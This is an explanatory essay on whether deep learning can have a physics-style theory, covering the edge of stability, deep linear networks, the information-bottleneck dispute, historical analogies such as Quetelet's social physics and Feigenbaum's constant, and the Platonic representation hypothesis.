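Researchers went from the first clear measurements to a mechanism and then to predictions of whole training runs in less than four years, whereas nearly seventy years passed between Kepler's third law and Newton's derivation of it. Jeremy Cohen, who led the first study and co-led the last, is one of the fourteen people who proposed learning mechanics, so their paper isn't a neutral assessment of this work. But Damian, Nichani and Lee were a separate group, and anyone with a modest computer can repeat the smaller experiments.

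### What the theory of the edge leaves open

Engineers almost never train with the full batch. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η or any other value set by the learning rate alone, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) is one attempt to find the counterpart of the edge for this kind of training. The equation for the average path doesn't yet cover small-batch training. The team derived the equation by informal reasoning and tested it on fairly small networks, and its predictions are less accurate at large learning rates.

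Nobody has explained why real networks sharpen, though theorists have proved that some highly simplified ones do. Simon told Imbue that a network's layers tend to align with one another and grow larger during training, and that both effects should raise the sharpness. He called these ideas "personal hunches".

It is also unclear how sharpness relates to a network's performance on new examples, though many researchers have suspected that low sharpness helps. Suppose the network that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another has to triple an input of 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness at a perfect solution is the sum of the squares of the two parameters. The sharpness is 10 for the parameters 1 and 3, but about 900 for 0.1 and 30. Both networks triple every input, so they do equally well on new examples. Huang and Deng make the same point about larger networks.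 The learning rate still affects which of the two solutions training can reach. At a learning rate of 0.1, the boundary is a sharpness of 20, so only the first solution is stable.

When the host of the Imbue interview asked how an engineer should use the edge of stability to choose a learning rate, Simon said it was hard to answer because so many other things affect the choice. At least for now, this is less useful than the fourteen ask a theory to be.

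### A network simple enough to solve

The network with two parameters is the smallest deep linear network. Such a network has several layers, but its units don't apply the usual rule to their sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without that rule, the layers together can compute only what a single layer could, but they learn differently from a single layer, and theorists can calculate how.

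Call the parameters *a* and *b*, and suppose that their product *p* should reach a target *s*. If the parameters start equal and training proceeds in very small steps, the gradient rule gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - p) = 2p\,(s - p)$$

The product grows slowly when it is near zero, because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter. It then speeds up, and slows down again as it approaches the target. A single parameter would instead follow *dp/dt* = *s* − *p*, which is fastest at the start. Now suppose that a task contains two separate patterns, one with strength 3 and one with strength 1, and that both products start at 0.001. The time needed to learn half of each pattern is:

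| | Pattern of strength 3 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two layers | 1.3 | 3.5 |

The one-layer network learns both patterns together, while the two-layer network learns the stronger one first, and its loss drops twice, each time after a plateau. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found exact solutions of this kind in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), and noted that ordinary networks also show long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. In real data, the patterns are the main ways inputs and outputs vary together. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks reproduce some features of how young children learn concepts, such as making broad distinctions before finer ones.

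The exact solutions require specially chosen starting parameters, simplified data and very small steps. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes a more basic limitation, which is that the trained network can compute only linear functions, so it could never learn modular addition or recognize when exactly one of two switches is on. The model shows how depth affects the order of learning, but it can't show how a network comes to represent a complicated rule.

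The lazy infinite network has the opposite weakness. It can learn complicated functions, but its training is as simple as that of a single layer. The first of the ten open problems in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* is to find a solvable model without either weakness. Theorists have found such models in special cases, including Gromov's network for modular addition, but not in general.

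### Arguments against looking for a theory

The fourteen answer five objections, the first being that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that experiments are now quick and plentiful, and that sciences usually take decades to develop. The length of the search does prove little, since a century passed between Dalton's atoms and Perrin's measurements. But a long failure can also mean that people are asking for the wrong kind of explanation, as William Thomson did when he looked for a mechanical model of electromagnetism. Simon says something similar about older theorists in his own field, who wanted a guarantee that a simple enough model would do well on new data, which didn't fit modern networks. The rapid progress on the edge of stability is better evidence that the new questions are good than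 the growing number of researchers, which the paper also mentions.

Others say that large language models are too complicated for any theory from first principles. The fourteen authors largely concede this for the near future and hope for partial theories of the pieces, like the rule for rescaling learning rates. This reply is sensible, and complexity alone doesn't rule out a theory, since a glass of water has far more molecules than any network has parameters. But water molecules are all alike, while the units of a trained network have specialized in different things. Averages may therefore describe a language model's training well and still omit most of what the model has learned.

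A related objection is that people care about what a model does, and a theory of parameters works at the wrong level to explain it. The paper answers that researchers need a physics, a biology and a psychology of neural networks, and that interpretability, the biology, can connect the other two. This is right, but it limits what the theory can promise. The fourteen authors want it to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work", but they also say it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. The work on sharpness, for example, would not reveal whether a chatbot is deceiving its user. The foundations would be useful for safety only if somebody connected them to the higher levels, and most of that work remains to be done.

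The fourth objection is that researchers need a theory of data rather than a theory of networks. The fourteen say researchers need both. The objection is strong, because different designs of network often perform about equally well, and the best derivation of a scaling exponent so far starts from the statistics of text. Simon told Imbue that the complexity is really in the data, and Kunin admitted that theorists sometimes consider the data last. Without a description of the data, learning mechanics would be like Newton's laws of motion without his law of gravity. It would describe how a network responds to a force but not what the forces are. But the data can't explain why training hovers at 2/η, since that value depends on the learning rate.

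Finally, some people think there is no point in trying to understand AI because AI will understand itself before humans do. The fourteen reply that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and in isolation, and that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand. The second reply is the least secure, because it is a forecast about a technology that changes quickly. An AI agent has already written a working mechanism for addition into the weights of a language model, which is the sort of work that human researchers in this field do. But the task was narrow and its answer was easy to check, so it doesn't show that an agent could produce a general theory alone.

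The third reply would hold even if the forecast were wrong. If an AI system proposed a theory of how AI systems learn, people would have good reason not to take its word for it. They could test the theory by training networks and comparing the results with its predictions, much as the 2021 team did with the formula for momentum. They would need to understand the theory well enough to know which experiments might refute it.

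### Views from outside the group

Huang and Deng, who are not among the fourteen, review much of the same research. They too think that physics offers a natural language for describing large networks, and that theorists should look for limits they can solve. But they are more guarded about how much theorists have established. They say, for example, that Ganguli's argument that poor valleys in the loss are rare relies on assumptions nobody has verified for practical networks. They also say that the model determines whether networks switch from lazy to rich learning sharply, as water turns to ice, or gradually.

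Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, said in the interview that practitioners had long regarded theory as more or less useless. He thinks a better theory could lead to a completely different way of building networks, but he also considers it possible that efficiency will improve by only 10 per cent. His acknowledgement that the gain may be small is more notable because his company funds Simon's work, which gives him an interest in its success.

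The fourteen expect a theory of learning mechanics to be able to solve their ten open problems within the next decade, so their optimism can at least be checked. One problem is to calculate scaling exponents in advance, and another includes explaining why sharpness rises. If most of the ten are still unsolved in 2036, the objection that decades have passed without a theory will be much harder to answer.

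## Whether the history of physics supports a physics of learned systems

Max Tegmark defends the physics of AI by appealing to history. Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*, a machine-made summary of his interview with Theories of Everything, reports him as recalling that many people found Faraday's field unscientific because nobody could see it. He adds that other subjects once considered outside science have since joined it, and takes the 2024 Nobel Prize as a sign that intelligence and computation now belong to physics. With atoms and cosmology included, the argument runs roughly as follows:

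1. Serious scientists once denied that fields, atoms and the universe as a whole were proper subjects for physics.
2. Physicists later made all of these central to their discipline.
3. Such denials are therefore a poor guide to what physics will come to include.
4. Critics now deny that the study of neural networks is physics.
5. Their denial therefore deserves little weight.

Tegmark tells a related story in Big Think's *The Meaning of Life*, where he is discussing consciousness and science in general. Galileo could calculate the path of a thrown apple or hazelnut, but he had no idea why the apple was red or the hazelnut hard. Maxwell's equations later brought light and colour within the reach of science, and quantum mechanics did the same for hardness. These examples show that physicists can explain far more than they once could. But colour and hardness are properties of matter, so they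 don't show that physics can include something that isn't matter or energy.

Tegmark himself has also drawn the boundary differently. In an interview from about 2024, Sana's *What we can't ignore in the AI revolution*, he said that eight years earlier his group had "switched from doing physics to doing machine learning". His MIT profile now lists his main research focus as "the physics of intelligence", which means using physics-based techniques to understand brains and AI. The profile counts this work as physics because of its methods, which is compatible with his interview remark if he was using "physics" there to mean a subject.

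### What the critics were objecting to

The argument's first premise is mostly false. Airy thought magnetism was plainly a matter for physicists, and Mach would have let even the psychology of the senses into physics. Only in cosmology did critics doubt a whole subject, and they still accepted that galaxies are made of matter. Here are the main objections in the eight cases, sorted by what they concerned:

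| Case | Objection | What answered it, or would answer it | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic fields | Lines of force are vague and add nothing to the inverse-square law | Hertz's waves, and a change in what physicists expected of an explanation | Evidence and method |
| Atoms | Nobody can observe them, and chemists can manage without them | Different ways of counting molecules gave similar numbers | Evidence and method |
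| Cosmology | There is only one universe, and theorists invent its laws | The background radiation and its spectrum | Method and evidence |
| 2024 Nobel Prize | The work is computer science | Agreement on what "physics" means | Name |
| Scaling laws | Flexible curves will fit almost any points | Exponents calculated before training, for many kinds of data and network | Evidence |
| Modular addition | Dissecting one small network gives no general laws | Results for whole classes of networks, so far on very simple tasks | Method and name |
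| Artificial language data | Effects in simplified worlds may vanish in real ones | Larger training runs, which have confirmed some predictions | Evidence |
| Learning mechanics | Networks are too complicated for a theory, or the theory would be too low-level to matter | Predictions of real training runs, including those with small random batches | Evidence and method |

The history of physics best supports the defenders against the criticism that their evidence is thin or their ideas are vague. Critics said the same of fields and atoms, and later measurements answered them. But measurements can't settle whether to call the work physics. New Humanist's *Mimicking the brain* (2024) asks whether the prize-winning research was a computer science discovery instead, and the answer depends on whether one defines physics by its subject, its method or its mathematics.

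### The attempts that failed

The historical argument is also based only on successes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of 100 attempts to extend physics to new subjects succeeded, and that sceptics attacked 9 of the 10 successes and 85 of the 90 failures. Of the 94 attempts they attacked, 9 succeeded, which is just under 10 per cent and almost the same as the overall success rate. In that case, the sceptics' objections would indeed deserve little weight, but a new attempt would still probably fail.

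One real failure was the "social physics" of the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet. In *A Treatise on Man* (1835), he pointed out how steady the figures from French criminal courts were:

| Year | People tried | Share convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 6,988 | 62.2% |
| 1827 | 6,929 | 61.1% |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 61.5% |
| 1829 | 7,373 | 60.7% |

Quetelet thought that constant social causes produced such figures. He compared the "average man" of a nation to the centre of gravity of a body, and hoped to find laws of society like those of astronomy.

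The number of trials is less steady than it looks. If each trial were an independent event with a fixed probability, a yearly total of about 7,200 would typically vary by its square root, or 85. Quetelet's totals vary by about 250. The German economist Wilhelm Lexis made comparisons of this kind in the 1870s and found that most social statistics vary much more than chance allows. (The ratio of boys to girls at birth was an exception.)

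The share of defendants convicted in Quetelet's figures looks like a better candidate for a law because it varies about as little as chance allows, but it depended on a voting rule that the legislature could change. In 1831 France began to require the votes of eight jurors out of twelve for a conviction, instead of seven, and the share fell to about 54 per cent.

His attempt to find a physics of society failed, but it probably contributed to the kinetic theory of gases. The astronomer John Herschel discussed his work in an 1850 essay that included a derivation of the bell-shaped curve of random errors. Maxwell's derivation of the speeds of gas molecules, published ten years later, is so similar that historians think he got the idea from Herschel.

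Ostwald's attempt to extend energetics to human life was much less useful. He proposed that happiness equals (*E* + *W*)(*E* − *W*), where *E* is the energy a person spends willingly and *W* the energy spent unwillingly. Nobody knew how to measure either quantity, so this was the kind of formula Duhem had warned against, with no rules to connect its symbols to measurements.

### Do networks learn by forgetting?

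Research on neural networks has produced a failure of its own. In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed that a good summary of some data keeps whatever helps to predict the answer and discards the rest. They called this the information bottleneck. If *X* is the input, *Y* the answer and *T* the summary, the best summary minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

Here *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and β sets the weight given to better prediction relative to a shorter summary.

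Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied this to training in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small networks to answer a yes-or-no question about 12 binary digits. They measured the information in each layer by dividing the range of every unit's output into 30 bins and recording only which bin each output fell in. At first the layers quickly gained information about the answer. Then, for most of the training, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the randomness of training makes a network lose irrelevant details about the input, and that this loss is why it does well on new examples.

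Andrew Saxe, who had earlier helped solve the deep linear network, and six colleagues tested these claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They suspected that the original results depended on the type of unit used. The original networks used tanh units, which convert every number to one between −1 and 1. By then, most engineers had switched to units that replace negative numbers with zero.

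A single unit is enough to show why this matters. Give it eight equally likely inputs, ±0.25, ±0.5, ±0.75 and ±1, which amount to 3 bits of information. The unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies its rule, and the experimenter sorts its output into bins 0.2 wide. The measured information is:

| Weight | Tanh unit | Unit that replaces negative numbers with zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
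| 1 | 2.5 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Weights often grow during training. As the weight of the tanh unit grows from 1 to 10, its outputs crowd together near −1 and 1 and end up in the same two bins, so the measured information falls. But the eight outputs are still all different, so reading them exactly would recover all 3 bits at every weight. The other type of unit has no upper limit on its output, so its outputs spread out and the measured information doesn't fall.

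Saxe and his colleagues found the same difference in whole networks. Networks with the newer units mostly didn't compress their inputs but still did well on new examples. Deep linear networks, for which the team could calculate the information exactly after adding a little noise, did the same. Tanh networks still compressed when trained on the full training set at every step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause the compression.

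Tishby's side replied that better estimates would reveal compression in the newer networks too. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues then showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that, in a network like the original one, the true mutual information between input and layer is either constant or infinite, depending on the kind of input, so it can't rise and fall during training. When they added noise inside the network to make the quantity meaningful, the mutual information fell when examples with the same answer moved closer together. This effect is real, but it is a change in geometry and doesn't occur in every network that learns well.

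A narrower version of the idea has survived. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues proved in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) that the amount of information a network keeps about its inputs can help set an upper limit on its errors on new examples. The broad claim that networks in general learn first by fitting and then by compressing has not held up.

This is a warning against announcing laws early, since an apparently general phenomenon depended on one component and one way of measuring. It also shows the method working well, because critics could replace the component and rerun the experiment, and they found the flaw in only a year. Quetelet's critics had to wait for the legislature to change the voting rule in French juries.

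### Machines made by people

The most common reason for treating neural networks differently from atoms or galaxies is that people make them. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) replies that thermodynamics grew out of the study of steam engines, and that condensed matter physicists arguably mostly study unnatural phenomena. He credits this point to his colleague Sho Yaida.

In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that no heat engine can exceed a certain efficiency, which depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern notation, with temperatures in kelvins, the limit is

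$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

An engine with a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 30 °C can turn at most 28 per cent of its heat into work, whether it runs on steam or air. Nobody designed this limit, and it also applies to hurricanes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* gives aircraft as a similar example. People built them largely by trial and error, and the theory of flight that resulted helped explain how birds fly.

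Contraptions' *The Physics of Intelligence* calls for equations that describe "the natural behavior of artificial systems". The phrase fits the edge of stability quite well, because engineers choose the learning rate but nobody programs the sharpness to rise until it reaches 2 divided by that rate.

Physicists have studied steam engines, so being artificial doesn't disqualify networks. But a steam engine is made of matter, and its temperature and pressure appear in the theory. A network is a calculation, and apart from rounding errors its loss follows the same path whether it is run on different chips or worked out with pencil and paper. The steam engine therefore can't be used to rebut a critic who objects that a network's behavior doesn't depend on what it physically runs on.

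One could reply by building a network out of physical units. Ganguli describes work on a Hopfield network made of atoms and light, in which an atom's excited and unexcited states serve as a unit's two states and photons passing between atoms serve as the connections. It can recall memories more robustly than Hopfield's original design. Studying this device is clearly physics, but that doesn't make studying a language model physics, just as building an abacus out of magnets wouldn't make arithmetic a branch of magnetism.

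### When the rules are already known

Liu counts it as an advantage that researchers already know a network's basic rules, but critics can turn this against him. Working out the consequences of known rules sounds more like mathematics or computer science. In *What's the difference*, he grants that AI and physics are not fully analogous, but gives three reasons why the subject isn't mathematics:

- Mathematicians mostly build upwards from axioms, while researchers can study a network at any level they like.
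- A network has a smallest and a largest part, while it is often unclear what an intermediate level of a mathematical argument would be.
- Mathematicians care more about rigour, often at the expense of being faithful to reality.

Liu exaggerates the contrast. In the 1790s, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of prime numbers and guessed a formula for how many primes lie below any given number. For one million, the formula gives 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. Mathematicians did not prove until 1896 that its percentage error shrinks towards zero as the numbers grow. Gauss had found an empirical law, yet people call it mathematics. Observing a system whose rules are known is therefore not enough to make the work physics.

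The better reply is that physicists often know the rules of the systems they study too. Ganguli cites "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that explaining how large-scale properties emerge from many simple parts is as fundamental as finding the smallest parts. For example, physicists have had the basic equation for electrons since 1926, but nobody explained superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, until 1957. They still disagree about why the materials discovered in 1986 superconduct at higher temperatures. Superconductivity is considered a problem in physics rather than mathematics, even though the equation is known.

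The work of Mitchell Feigenbaum is an even closer parallel, because he began with a calculation and no matter at all. In 1975, he was using a pocket calculator to repeat the rule

$$x \to r\,x\,(1 - x)$$

For *r* just below 3, *x* settles on a single value. Above 3 it alternates between two values, above 3.449 it cycles through four, above 3.544 through eight, and above 3.564 through sixteen. The gaps between these thresholds are 0.449, 0.095 and 0.020, each between four and five times smaller than the last. With further doublings the ratio approaches 4.669. Feigenbaum found the same number for quite different rules, as long as their graphs had a single smooth hump. In 1982, Albert Libchaber and colleagues heated liquid mercury from below, watched its motion go through the same doublings, and measured a ratio of about 4.4.

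Gradient descent is also a rule that a computer applies repeatedly. If a regularity found in such a calculation turned up in brains, or in some material that learns, it would be much harder to say that it belonged only to computer science. Hopfield's model has passed such a test with the ring of neurons in the fly, but the laws of trained networks haven't yet.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued instead in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), that "each new machine that is built is an experiment," because building a machine and watching it run answers a question about nature. They knew that anyone can inspect a program's workings, but they thought experiments were still necessary because people usually can't predict from the design what a complicated program will do. The behavior of neural networks is extremely hard to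 predict from their design.

Newell and Simon, however, were arguing that computer science is an empirical science, not that it is physics. Their argument counters the claim that artificial systems with known rules leave nothing to discover. But it also allows critics of the name "physics" to call research on networks computer science, even if that research is experimental, quantitative and surprising. Greenspan (2025), in *Is AI Physical?*, is keen to apply physics to AI but also asks whether the parts of AI that work might really be theoretical computer science.

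### Why physicists may have had it easy

Knowing the rules of a network may not help much if the network has no simple description. Roberts attributes the success of physics to what he calls sparsity, meaning that a theory has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are experiments it describes. If every group of parts in a 100-part system could interact in its own way, physicists would have about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, interactions to measure and could never finish. If only pairs interact, there are 4,950. If the parts stand in a line and each affects only its neighbours, there are about 100, and if the same rule applies everywhere, a single measurement might be enough.

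Physicists have been lucky that the laws they found are mostly local and the same everywhere. Neural networks often aren't like that. A unit in one layer may be connected to every unit in the next, and each connection has its own learned strength. This is a serious difficulty for the historical argument, since the methods of physics may have succeeded so often partly because physicists used them on systems with unusually simple laws.

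Roberts's reply starts from the tasks that networks learn. There are 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, possible pictures made of nine black or white pixels. There are 2<sup>512</sup> ways to label all of these pictures "yes" or "no", or about 10<sup>154</sup>, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Averaged over all those labellings, no method of learning does better than guessing on unseen pictures. Networks do much better than guessing on real photographs, so real photographs must have a great deal of structure, such as objects made of parts. Roberts therefore thinks that learning and physics both depend on sparsity, and that physicists are well placed to study it.

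Learning would be hopeless without structure in the task, but even a simple task can have a complicated solution. The network that adds modulo 113 turned out to have a short description. Researchers don't know whether a language model has one at any useful level of detail.

Greenspan says that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, for example by assuming everything follows a bell curve, and that their tricks and intuitions may work in physics only because the rest of physics supports them. One of the standards she wants researchers to borrow is consistency, which requires a new theory to agree with an older one wherever the older one works. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, gives Newton's results when gravity is weak. Research on neural networks has few established theories to check a new one against, so a mistaken simplification is more likely to go unnoticed.

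### Human data and changing designs

The planets stayed in the same orbits while Kepler and Newton studied them, but engineers keep changing neural networks. Tegmark told Sana that transformers will be remembered as "the vacuum tubes of AI", an early technology that better designs will replace. If he is right, some of the regularities researchers are now recording will become obsolete.

Owen Richardson won the 1928 Nobel Prize in Physics for a law about how electrons escape from hot metal, the process on which vacuum tubes depend. Most of the tubes are gone, but the law still holds because it applies to hot metal in general. This history suggests that defenders of a physics of AI have to show that some of their results apply to learning in general.

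The best-known attempt is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. It proposes that as networks get better, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The team compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures and language models the captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and they did the same for its caption with the language model. They measured similarity between the two models by the share of items that appeared on both lists.

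Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that between one and two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, though far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or reflects important differences.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues objected in 2026 that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks whether or not they have learned the same things. When networks have many more units than there are test examples, unrelated examples tend to lie at almost equal distances from one another in each network, and this alone can make two networks look alike. To correct for this, Gröger's team shuffled the examples, so that the picture of a dog might go with the caption for a bridge and any similarity that remained had to be spurious.

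After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, even between pictures and text, but no longer in how close those items were. This supports a weaker claim than a shared model of reality: different kinds of networks seem, to some extent, to represent the same things as similar.

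Even this agreement might come from people rather than from the world, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. In the Sana interview, Tegmark mentions researchers who took lists of numbers representing English words and similar lists for Italian words, then rotated and shifted one set until it matched the other, which gave them a fairly good dictionary. The match could reflect what speakers of both languages like to write about. He also describes looking inside a language model and finding a map with cities in roughly the right places. The model learned the map from human writing, but the cities' locations don't depend on what people write, so the map reflects the world to some extent.

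A better test would use data that people did not select. Researchers could train one network on satellite images taken at regular intervals and another on weather measurements from the same places, then check whether both networks represent the same places as similar. They would also have to vary the design of the networks, since a shared design can itself produce similarities.
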